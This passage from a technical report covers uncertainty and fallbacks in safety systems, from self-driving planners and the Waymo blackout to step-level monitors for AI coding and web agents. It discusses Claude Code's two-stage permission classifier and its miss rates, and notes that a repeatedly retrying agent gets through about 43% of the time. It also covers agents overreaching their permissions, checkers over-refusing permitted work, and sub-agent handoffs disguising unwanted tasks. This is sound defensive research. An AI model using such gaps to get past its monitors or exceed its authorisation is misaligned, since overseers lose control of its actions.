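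The odds of "unsafe" start at 1 to 99. An "unsafe" reading multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a "safe" reading divides them by 9.

| Reading | Raw label | Belief that the ground is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1% |
| First | Unsafe | 8.3% |
| Second | Unsafe | 45% |
| Third | Unsafe | 88% |
| Fourth | Unsafe | 98.5% |
| Fifth | Safe | 88% |

The fifth reading reverses the label, but it only returns the belief to where it was after the third. A rule that counts consecutive flags would have reset to zero.

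This formula is too stubborn for things that can change, such as whether a road is clear. After 20 "safe" readings, it would take 23 "unsafe" ones to push the belief above 50%. The usual cure is to allow for a change before each update:

p ← p + c(1−p),

where c is the chance that a clear road has become blocked since the last reading. With c = 1%, the belief never drops below about 0.13%, and two "unsafe" readings bring it to roughly 50%. The planner then reacts much faster to a real obstacle, but two false flags in a row have the same effect.

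### Reading the same text again

Multiplying the odds by 9 each time is correct only if the judge's errors are independent given the true state. Errors caused by fresh sensor noise may be nearly independent, but errors across four readings of one text by one language model are not, because whatever misled the model the first time is still in the text. If the model always repeats its first verdict, four flags carry no more information than one, and the belief should be 8.3% instead of 98.5%.

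Partial dependence between readings is nearly as bad. Suppose something in the wording makes the model flag the same 5% of harmless texts on every reading, while its other false flags are random. The chance that every reading flags the text is then at least 5% if the text is harmless, and at most 100% if it is harmful. So however many times the model rereads the text, an unbroken run of flags can raise the odds that it is harmful by a factor of 20 at most, from 1/99 to 20/99. That is a probability of about 17%, whereas a planner that treated the readings as independent would become nearly certain.

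There is a hint of this in Rhodes's experiment, where five readings at temperature 1.0 often agreed even on conditions that needed a judge. Robots have a similar problem, because a robot's inputs along one run are highly correlated over time (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*).

A monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every turn causes a second kind of double counting, because its latest score already includes the evidence behind the earlier ones. If the score is a calibrated probability, the planner should replace the old value with the new one. Where readings partly overlap, an engineer can raise each likelihood ratio to a power below one, fitted to recorded cases, so that with a power of 1/4, for example, four flags count as one. A different kind of judge, such as a fixed rule in code, would probably add more information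 than another reading by the same model, since it is less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

### Acting before the doubt is settled

A doubt, like an error, matters only if it affects the plan, and *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies this test to perception in self-driving cars. When a doubt does matter, a planner can often postpone the choice. This is contingency planning: the planner prepares a separate plan for each possibility but makes all of them begin with the same actions. Many versions build on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Branch MPC minimises

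Σ Pᵢ J(plan i), with all plans identical until time k,

where Pᵢ is the probability of possibility i and J is the cost of following plan i if that possibility is true. At time k, the branching time, the car commits to one plan.

Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, simulated a car approaching a traffic light whose colour it could not detect until it got closer. One planner assumed the light was red. Another planned for green and kept an emergency plan in case of red. A third, which used branching, gave each colour a probability of 50%.

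The planner that assumed the light would be red never did better than the branching planner, because it wasted time at every green light. The planner that assumed green did about as well as the branching planner when red lights were rare. It did worse as red lights became more common, because it had to brake abruptly for them, while the branching planner slowed down a little in advance.

A rough calculation shows why slowing early is worthwhile. At 15 metres a second, a car that first reads the light 30 metres before the stop line needs to brake at 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s² if the light is red. If the car has already slowed to 12 metres a second, 2.4 m/s² is enough. If the light is green, slowing early has delayed the car by about half a second.

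Contingency planning also protects against flips, and the tests with the MTR and Autobot predictors gave some evidence of this. Before the branching time, the car does the same thing whichever possibility looks more likely, so a change of label can't reverse its course. A change in the probabilities shifts the shared part of the plan only somewhat.

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, measured the benefit of contingency planning in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles. A neural network made six predictions for each vehicle. For each prediction, the planner worked out which stretch of road its own car could safely use, then combined stretches that largely overlapped. This usually left a few distinct cases, and the main version of the planner planned for two of them.

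| Planner | Completed | Aborted | Collided | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the likeliest prediction | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.84 m/s |
| Makes one plan to suit the four likeliest | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.40 m/s |
| Makes two plans with a shared beginning | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.17 m/s |

The single plan for four predictions was safe but overcautious, because it could not account for what the car would learn in the next second or two. Adding a third branch did not raise the success rate. Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The other drivers were also simulated by a standard formula, so collisions might be more likely in real traffic.

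A car can't postpone its choice forever. In one scene with 12 other road users, Bouzidi and colleagues estimated that the car needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what the others would do but could keep both options open for only 0.9 seconds. Their planner replaced the faster option with a more cautious one that allowed the longer wait. A contingency planner uses the wait to move the car to where either plan will work, whereas Uber's action suppression held back the brakes while it waited for confirmation.

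The method covers only the possibilities on the planner's list. In Tempe, Uber's software alternated between two predictions, and a plan that suited both would still have left out a pedestrian walking across. Hidden road users are often missing from the list too. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most existing schemes do not explicitly assess what may be out of sight.

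### A backup controller and a rule for using it

Engineers who don't trust the main planner can put a simpler one beside it. In the Simplex architecture, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), a high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state and hands control to a simple, trusted controller when it detects danger. Runtime assurance is the broader term for such arrangements. One example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) is Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

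*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup be simple, verified and able to keep or restore safety, so it doesn't have to do the main controller's job.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The monitor checks only at intervals, so it must also allow for the worst the main controller could do before the next check. For a car driving towards a stationary obstacle, it should switch when the remaining distance is no more than

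vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b),

where v is the speed, Δ the time between checks, a the hardest the main controller can accelerate and b the backup's braking. At 20 metres a second with b = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. With a = 3 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must switch at 36.4 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, it must switch a metre earlier.

This rule allows any mistake by the neural network that the backup can still repair, and it doesn't require guessing whether the network is right. A flickering label inside the network therefore doesn't affect which of the two controls the car until the car gets close to the limit.

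Near the limit, control can switch rapidly back and forth between the main controller and the backup. After one tenth of a second of braking, the car in the example has slowed to 19.4 metres a second. It has 34.4 metres left and needs 34.3, so the same rule would let the main controller take over again at once. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design avoids the problem by never switching back to the main controller. Nesti and colleagues list hysteresis and blending among the alternatives. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time so that the backup steadies the system before giving up control.

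Working out which states are recoverable is often the hardest part. The backup takes over too late if the estimate is too generous, and keeps interrupting a controller that was doing well if it is too strict. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, worked on this problem for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They did the heavy calculation in advance for many ranges of operating conditions. While the robot drives, the monitor assembles the recoverable region for the current conditions and can choose among several backups.

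The monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds to decide and at most 4.13, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. Jäger and colleagues report that the system kept the robot safe when they injected faults and, on the physical robot, protected a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. The same calculation would be much harder for a car in traffic than for a path-following robot, which has only two error values to control, its distance from the path and its heading.

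They chose switching over a safety filter or blending. A safety filter alters the main controller's command as little as possible, but near the edge of the safe region it can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Blending mixes both controllers' commands in proportions that depend on the state, which gives smoother motion. But if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, an even mixture steers straight into it. Blending two language models' probabilities, as CPR does, carries less of this risk because the system still picks one token at a time.

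### When the backup can't rely on the sensors

A backup controller is of little use if it depends on the same faulty camera as the main one. Sinha and colleagues designed fallback-safe MPC to avoid this problem. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that uses only sensors that work without it. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the camera, such as being parked in a field.

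Both plans must start with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the robot has already taken the first step of the fallback plan and can carry out the rest.

In a simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road with safe landing ground on both sides. The fallback-safe controller kept the drone able to land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller looked for a landing place only after the drone's camera had failed, and landed on the road. These tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how the method performs when there are false alarms.

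In a second simulation, with a realistic monitor, an aircraft taxied along a runway using position estimates from a neural network. The network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and rain, snow or darkness could spoil its estimates. The fallback was to brake to a stop. To choose the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs and, from each run with a fault, took only the first moment when the estimate was too far off. Separate runs are independent, so taking one moment from each avoids the correlation between frames that would undermine a running belief.

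If A runs contain a fault, the chance that the monitor misses a new fault is at most

δ + 1/(A+1),

where δ is a risk level that the engineer chooses, provided that conditions stay the same. A useful guarantee of 10% needs at least 10 recorded faults, and one of 1% needs at least 100. In 900 test runs, the share of runs with a needless alarm was close to zero even at a guarantee of 5%. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

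The fallback still stopped some aircraft unnecessarily. A little over 80% of the runs that triggered it would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, the position estimate was bad but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so an alarm caused by a passing shower would end the trip.

### Limiting what a language model can set

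A learned component can also have limited authority from the start. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) applies this to a simulated radio transmitter that divides its power among eight channels. An ordinary optimisation program sets the power of each channel every few milliseconds. Every few seconds, a language model reads the state of the channels and an instruction in plain English, such as "favour channels 7 and 8". The model can change only the weight that the program gives each channel and the cap on total power.

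The system checks and softens each answer before using it:

1. It replaces negative weights with zero and scales the rest to add up to 1.
2. It forces the power cap into a fixed range.
3. It smooths the settings with an exponential moving average that gives each new answer a weight of 0.5.
4. If the answer is missing or unreadable, it keeps the last valid settings.

The program never waits for the language model, and it enforces the cap whatever the model answers. Suppose the weights are equal, at 0.125 each, and one erratic answer puts all the weight on channel 8. Averaging this answer with the current weights raises channel 8 to 0.56, and a sensible answer at the next call lowers it to 0.34. Each further sensible answer halves the remaining error.

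In one test, Wadayama told the language model (gpt-oss-20b) to equalise the information carried by the channels, then reversed their quality halfway through, so that the best became the worst. The model changed the weights at its next call. At the end, the gap between the best and worst channel was 0.22 bits, compared with 0.55 for the program with fixed equal weights. This comparison favours the language model, because the program on its own was maximising the total, not equalising the channels. A one-line rule that gave weak channels more weight might have done as well. The same model also followed four quite different instructions without any change to the code, which is a more distinctive result.

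The guarantee covers only what the program enforces. The transmitter can't exceed its power cap, but badly chosen weights could still leave an important channel with too little power for several seconds. If the language model had failed just as the strong and weak channels swapped, holding the last valid setting would also have kept the transmitter favouring the formerly weak channels, which were now the strongest. This is the opposite of what the instruction asked for.

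### When stopping and asking for help does harm

For many machines, the simplest fallback is to stop and ask a person. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis did this at the same time on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that its choice is the safest one. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

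At a hearing in March, city officials said that more than 1,500 robotaxis had been stuck for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Its staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars during the blackout, and first responders moved two more. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency services, according to a summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

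Requests for help can stay manageable for years and then overwhelm the staff within minutes. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute. If the requests are independent, about ten arrive per minute, and fewer than one minute in 500 brings more than 20. Ten operators who take 30 seconds per request can handle 20 a minute, which is normally enough. If a power cut raises the rate to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait another 15 minutes. Even if demand then returns to normal immediately, the queue takes half an hour to clear.

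The staffing calculation, like the running belief over repeated readings, fails because it treats events with a common cause as independent. An agent that pauses to hand its session to a human relies on the same limited staff.

The doubt behind each request may have been small. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, and Waymo describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the fault seemed to lie in "operational management", not in the cars' software. That seems fair about the driving, but asking for help and choosing where to wait were also part of the system's design, and both were safe only if somebody answered quickly.

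The harm from a stopped car depends on where it stops and how many others have stopped. Hundreds of cars stopped in traffic lanes can block a fire engine, where one would be a nuisance. Waymo told California's regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In Sinha and colleagues' terms, a live traffic lane is a poor recovery set. Engineering standards for automated driving use the phrase "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why this concept needs a minimum standard that a stopped car has to meet.

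Waymo has since changed both its cars and its staffing, though at the hearing it could not say how many people it had added for surges. The main technical change is that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said that cars can then cross dark junctions without asking for help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A California law also gives operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

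The message gives every car strong evidence that a dark signal is out of order, so fewer cars are left in doubt. It also makes their decisions depend on one source, so a mistaken message could mislead many cars at once. Each car therefore still needs to check the signal in front of it.

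## Monitors that check an agent step by step

An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions. Checking each action before it runs can prevent harm that a monitor reading the finished record could only report, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with probability f, the errors are independent, and a single flag counts against the whole task. Over n steps, the chance of a false alarm is

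1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless 100-step run. To keep that chance down to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 1,950. Checking the other steps does little for detection if the harm lies in a single step, because the monitor can catch it only at that step.

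Clustered errors do less damage under this rule. If false flags still affected 1% of steps but came in bursts of five on average, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 steps would be about 19%.

### Judging a step before the end is known

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of monitoring on 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Three language models had written the solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers, helped by physicists and other language models, had marked the first false step in each. Eight models acted as monitors. In one condition, they read the finished solution. In the other, they saw one more step at a time and decided whether the newest step introduced an error. A flag on any step counted as a flag on the whole solution.

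| Measure, averaged over monitors | Finished solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First false step located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

Yeadon and colleagues warn that their stepwise condition changed several things at once. It hid the later steps, split the solution into pieces and required a decision on each piece, so false alarms could accumulate in long solutions. They take the result as evidence that live monitoring can be harder than tests on finished text suggest, but they do not use the gap to measure how much harder.

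Missed errors probably caused nearly all the loss. The averages imply that monitors passed about 65% of the sound solutions in both conditions, so false alarms were about equally common. The instructions may explain some of the missed errors, because they told the step-by-step monitor to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. Once it overlooked an error, it would not return to it. A monitor with the whole solution could still notice the error from its consequences.

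The solutions were also short, with a median of 10 to 12.5 steps among the faulty ones. Claude Fable 5, the best monitor, wrongly flagged 3.3% of sound solutions when checking step by step. If that was the rate for ten steps and the errors were independent, the rate for a hundred steps would be about 29%.

Another experiment in the study showed that monitors rely heavily on the final answer. Without a reference answer, seven monitors had located the first false step exactly in 177 cases. When the researchers presented the solution's wrong answer as certified correct, the monitors accepted the solution in 98 of those cases, although the reasoning had not changed. A monitor that checks an agent mid-task has no final answer to rely on.

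### Betting on the evidence

A statistical method called testing by betting can keep the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at every step that a warning will appear. Its wealth grows when a warning appears and shrinks otherwise, and the system intervenes once the wealth reaches a set threshold.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use the formula

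E(t) = E(t−1) × exp(λX(t)) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)), with E(0) = 1.

X(t) is 1 if there is a warning at step t and 0 if not, p₀ is the highest warning rate to expect when the agent is doing well, and λ sets the size of the bet. The system intervenes when E(t) ≥ 1/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false interventions.

If the true chance of a warning is p, the wealth changes on average by a factor of

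(1 − p + p exp(λ)) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)),

which is at most 1 as long as p is no higher than p₀. The monitor is then playing a game that is fair or losing. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 0.01, the limit is a wealth of 100, and a healthy agent has at most a 1% chance of an intervention over the whole task.

Suppose p₀ = 5% and λ = ln 19. Each warning then multiplies the wealth by 10, and each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.53. Two warnings at the start bring it to 100. Reaching 100 takes five warnings in a row after ten quiet steps, and 30 after 100 quiet steps. An agent that behaves well for a long time and then goes wrong can therefore set off many warnings before the monitor intervenes. A designer could limit this by restarting the bet from time to time, but each restart would add another chance of a false intervention.

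In this simple form, the guarantee requires the chance of a warning to stay at or below p₀ at every step of a healthy run, given everything that has happened so far. Warnings don't have to be independent, but the requirement fails when false warnings come in bursts, because one false warning then makes another much more likely. Chen and colleagues require only that the average of these chances over the run so far stays below p₀ throughout the monitoring period, in all but a share ε₀ of healthy runs. The rate of false interventions is then at most α + ε₀. When the warning rules are learned from training data, Chen and colleagues also assume that future runs resemble past ones of the same kind, and that changing a few training runs wouldn't change the rules' behavior much.

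The method was tested on a coding agent that used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, to fix bugs in real software. A language model generated possible warning signs, and a search over 180 recorded runs combined some of them into seven rules about repeated failed actions, tool errors, and editing and testing activity. On 120 further runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens, and 21.6% of the runs that continued succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs without a monitor.

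The false-intervention rate was 13.6%, slightly above the nominal 11% (α = 1% plus ε₀ = 10%). With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the guarantee.

The warnings were weak evidence, since they could appear on up to 68% of the steps of a typical successful run. With the experiment's settings, each warning raised the wealth by about 6.5% and each step without one lowered it by about 23%, so an intervention took 73 steps to trigger even if every step produced a warning. That delay is acceptable for abandoning a hopeless task to save money, but a monitor meant to stop an agent from deleting a database has to act on a single step.

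### When the agent disagrees with itself

An agent's inconsistency can also be a warning sign. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. At each step, they asked the agent ten times for its intention, its next action and the change it expected on the page, and measured how much the answers differed. They also recorded simpler signs of trouble that needed no extra queries, such as repeated actions and error messages.

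In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. It should have opened the list of years, but it clicked "Previous Month" twice. The repeated click raised the risk estimate based on the simpler signs to 0.82, but the estimate based on the ten answers stayed near 0.63. Two steps later, the ten answers included seven different things to click on, and that estimate jumped to 0.96. An agent that makes the same mistake every time gives consistent answers, so a monitor that checks only for inconsistency can miss the mistake.

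Across 1,576 runs on two sets of tasks, Pan and colleagues set each monitor to cut off at most 20% of the successful runs. Inconsistency alone caught about 33% of the failing runs on both sets. The simpler signs caught 43% on one set and 45% on the other, and combining the two made little difference. The simpler signs were the better choice in these tests, since measuring inconsistency also takes more computation, with the agent asked ten times at every step.

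The training labels mattered more than the choice of evidence. If every step of a failed run is labelled as failing, the monitor learns to flag the sensible early steps found in many failed runs. Pan and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from that error onward as failing. At a risk threshold of 0.5, this cut the share of successful runs stopped by mistake from about 90% to 28%. The comparison used the same threshold for both sets of labels, so any change that lowered the scores overall would have produced part of that drop.

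### A third verdict

A monitor that can only allow or block an action has to choose even when the evidence is evenly balanced. It can avoid some bad choices if it has the option to ask the user. Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, and that letting a harmful action through costs C, blocking a harmless one costs B, and asking a question costs A. If the user always answers correctly, asking is the cheapest choice when

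A/C < p < 1 − A/B.

With C = 100, B = 5 and A = 1, the monitor should ask whenever p is between 1% and 80%. If the penalty for an interruption, A, rises to 4, the range shrinks to 4%–20%.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to choose between "continue", "ask" and "stop". In each unsafe run in the training data, they marked the first visible sign of risk, the step that broke the rules, and the last step at which stopping could still prevent the harm. The reward for each verdict depended on its timing.

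| Time of the verdict | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, with harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last chance | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gu and colleagues tested the monitor on 4,033 recorded runs. The 8-billion-parameter version failed to intervene in time in 21.7% of the unsafe runs and raised no flags in 74.8% of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same instructions without special training, missed 22.2% of the unsafe runs and raised no flags in 88.5% of the safe ones. A false flag at any step counted against a safe run, so the figures for safe runs include errors that accumulate across steps. AgentDoG, a monitor designed to judge whole runs, missed 8.2% of the unsafe runs but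 flagged more than half of the safe ones.

The recordings can't show whether asking helped, because no user was there to answer. The test counted "ask" as an intervention if the monitor also rated the risk at 50 or more out of 100, and as "continue" otherwise.

A monitor also has to find the decisions worth asking about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, using real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made on its own. None of the eight models scored above 0.52 out of 1 for identifying that decision, even with the evidence already organised.

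### Claude Code's two-stage check

Claude Code's auto mode became the default on three subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo with version control. For the rest, Anthropic uses two stages:

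1. A fast check answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the first stage flags the action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before it decides.

An action is blocked only if both stages flag it. The table shows what the second stage changed when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the classifier.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
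| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false flags, but it also let through about 11% of the overreaching actions the first stage had caught. With 52 cases, the true miss rate of the whole check could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

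In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by editing the classifier's instructions but found no change worth its side effects.

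The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate probe checks that content for such instructions before the agent reads it. Leaving out both also improved results on the overreach test. It probably makes verdicts more stable too, since irrelevant documents reversed some verdicts in the guardrail experiment described earlier.

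The agent gets the reason for a block and an instruction not to try to get around the decision. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry once. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the approvals. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, the program ends instead.

### Compared with people

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve", so the person's error rate matters as much as the classifier's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode caught 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that auto mode had allowed.

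The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier than the 52 real cases. Anthropic still recommends that a person review important changes to live systems.

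The experiment also bears on the third verdict, asking the user. In the example with costs of 100, 5 and 1, suppose users catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions they are asked about. Asking is then never the best choice, because whenever the risk is high enough to make asking better than allowing, blocking is better than asking. But people don't treat every question the same way. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users may therefore give better answers to occasional questions about something important than to frequent prompts.

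Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

The safety research company Apollo Research also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. An update that improves a classifier overall can still reverse some of its correct verdicts.

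### Independent tests with worse results

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key specified what the agent was allowed to change in each task.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
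|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, mainly because the checkers lacked information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the relevant rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence on what the agent could change and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the forbidden actions and blocked 2% of the permitted ones. Codex missed 20% to 26% and Qwen Code 20%, and both blocked 3% or less of the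 permitted actions.

The sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 new runs that included it, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action.

The verdicts were also unstable. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. At least six verdicts changed between the second and third time.

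A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses on the 24 actions fell from ten to one, but only because the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Blocking is the safe fallback when a verdict is occasionally missing, but here it made the miss rate look excellent when the checker was giving no verdicts at the second stage.

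Even a clear request can have effects that its text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's system first ran each command in an isolated copy and gave the approver a short report of what had changed. It blocked both commands, and the reasons it gave led the agent to finish the jobs safely, for instance by backing up the database and running only the needed part of the update. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

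### How often the limits stop harmless work

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 checked actions has two false blocks on average and an 86% chance of at least one. If each block ended the session, auto mode would be of little use for long tasks.

The limit of three blocked actions in a row would almost never stop harmless work if the errors were independent. The chance that three given actions in a row are all falsely blocked would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. The chance of such a run anywhere in 500 actions would be about one in 31,000.

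But retries, like repeated readings of one text, are not independent, because the agent is still trying to do the same job. Nobody has published how often a retry is blocked after a false block, so assume that it happens half the time. Each new false block then has a 25% chance of becoming three in a row, and with two new ones per session on average, the chance of reaching the limit is

1 − e^(−2 × 0.25) ≈ 39%.

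If Anthropic's 0.4% already includes blocked retries, there are fewer new false blocks, and the chance is between 20% and 25%. Either way, it is thousands of times higher than it would be under independence.

The limit of 20 blocks per session differs in that harmless actions don't reset the count. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks take about 5,000 checked actions to accumulate. Few people would reach that in an afternoon, but an agent that runs for days might, and it would then stop even if the classifier were working as intended. A betting rule would avoid this because each step without a block reduces the weight of earlier blocks.

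Work that looks risky reaches both limits much sooner. At the 37% false-block rate that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code, 20 blocks would take about 54 checked actions, and three in a row would take about 30, even if the errors were independent. That rate comes from tasks with unclear permissions, so it should not apply to ordinary programming.

The limits also have to stop an agent that keeps attempting something harmful. If the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, it blocks three in a row with probability 0.83³, or 57%, and at least one gets through in the other 43% of cases. Without a limit, an agent that kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. A lower limit would be safer but would interrupt more harmless work.

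### Checks when agents delegate

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, Anthropic runs the classifier at both ends of the handoff. The first check comes before the sub-agent starts, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for and refuse the handoff. Inside the sub-agent's conversation, the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look fully authorised.

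The second check happens after the sub-agent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, because even one with a harmless task may have read hostile instructions along the way. If it flags anything, auto mode adds a warning to the results and still passes them to the lead agent. A false flag does little harm, because the lead agent can still use the results with more care. However, the check happens too late to undo any harmful actions it correctly flags.

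Each sub-agent adds two handoff checks, so a job with 100 sub-agents would have 200. Anthropic has not reported a false-positive rate for these checks, but if it were 0.4%, the same as for ordinary actions, the chance of at least one false flag among them would be 55%.

### Codex's automatic review

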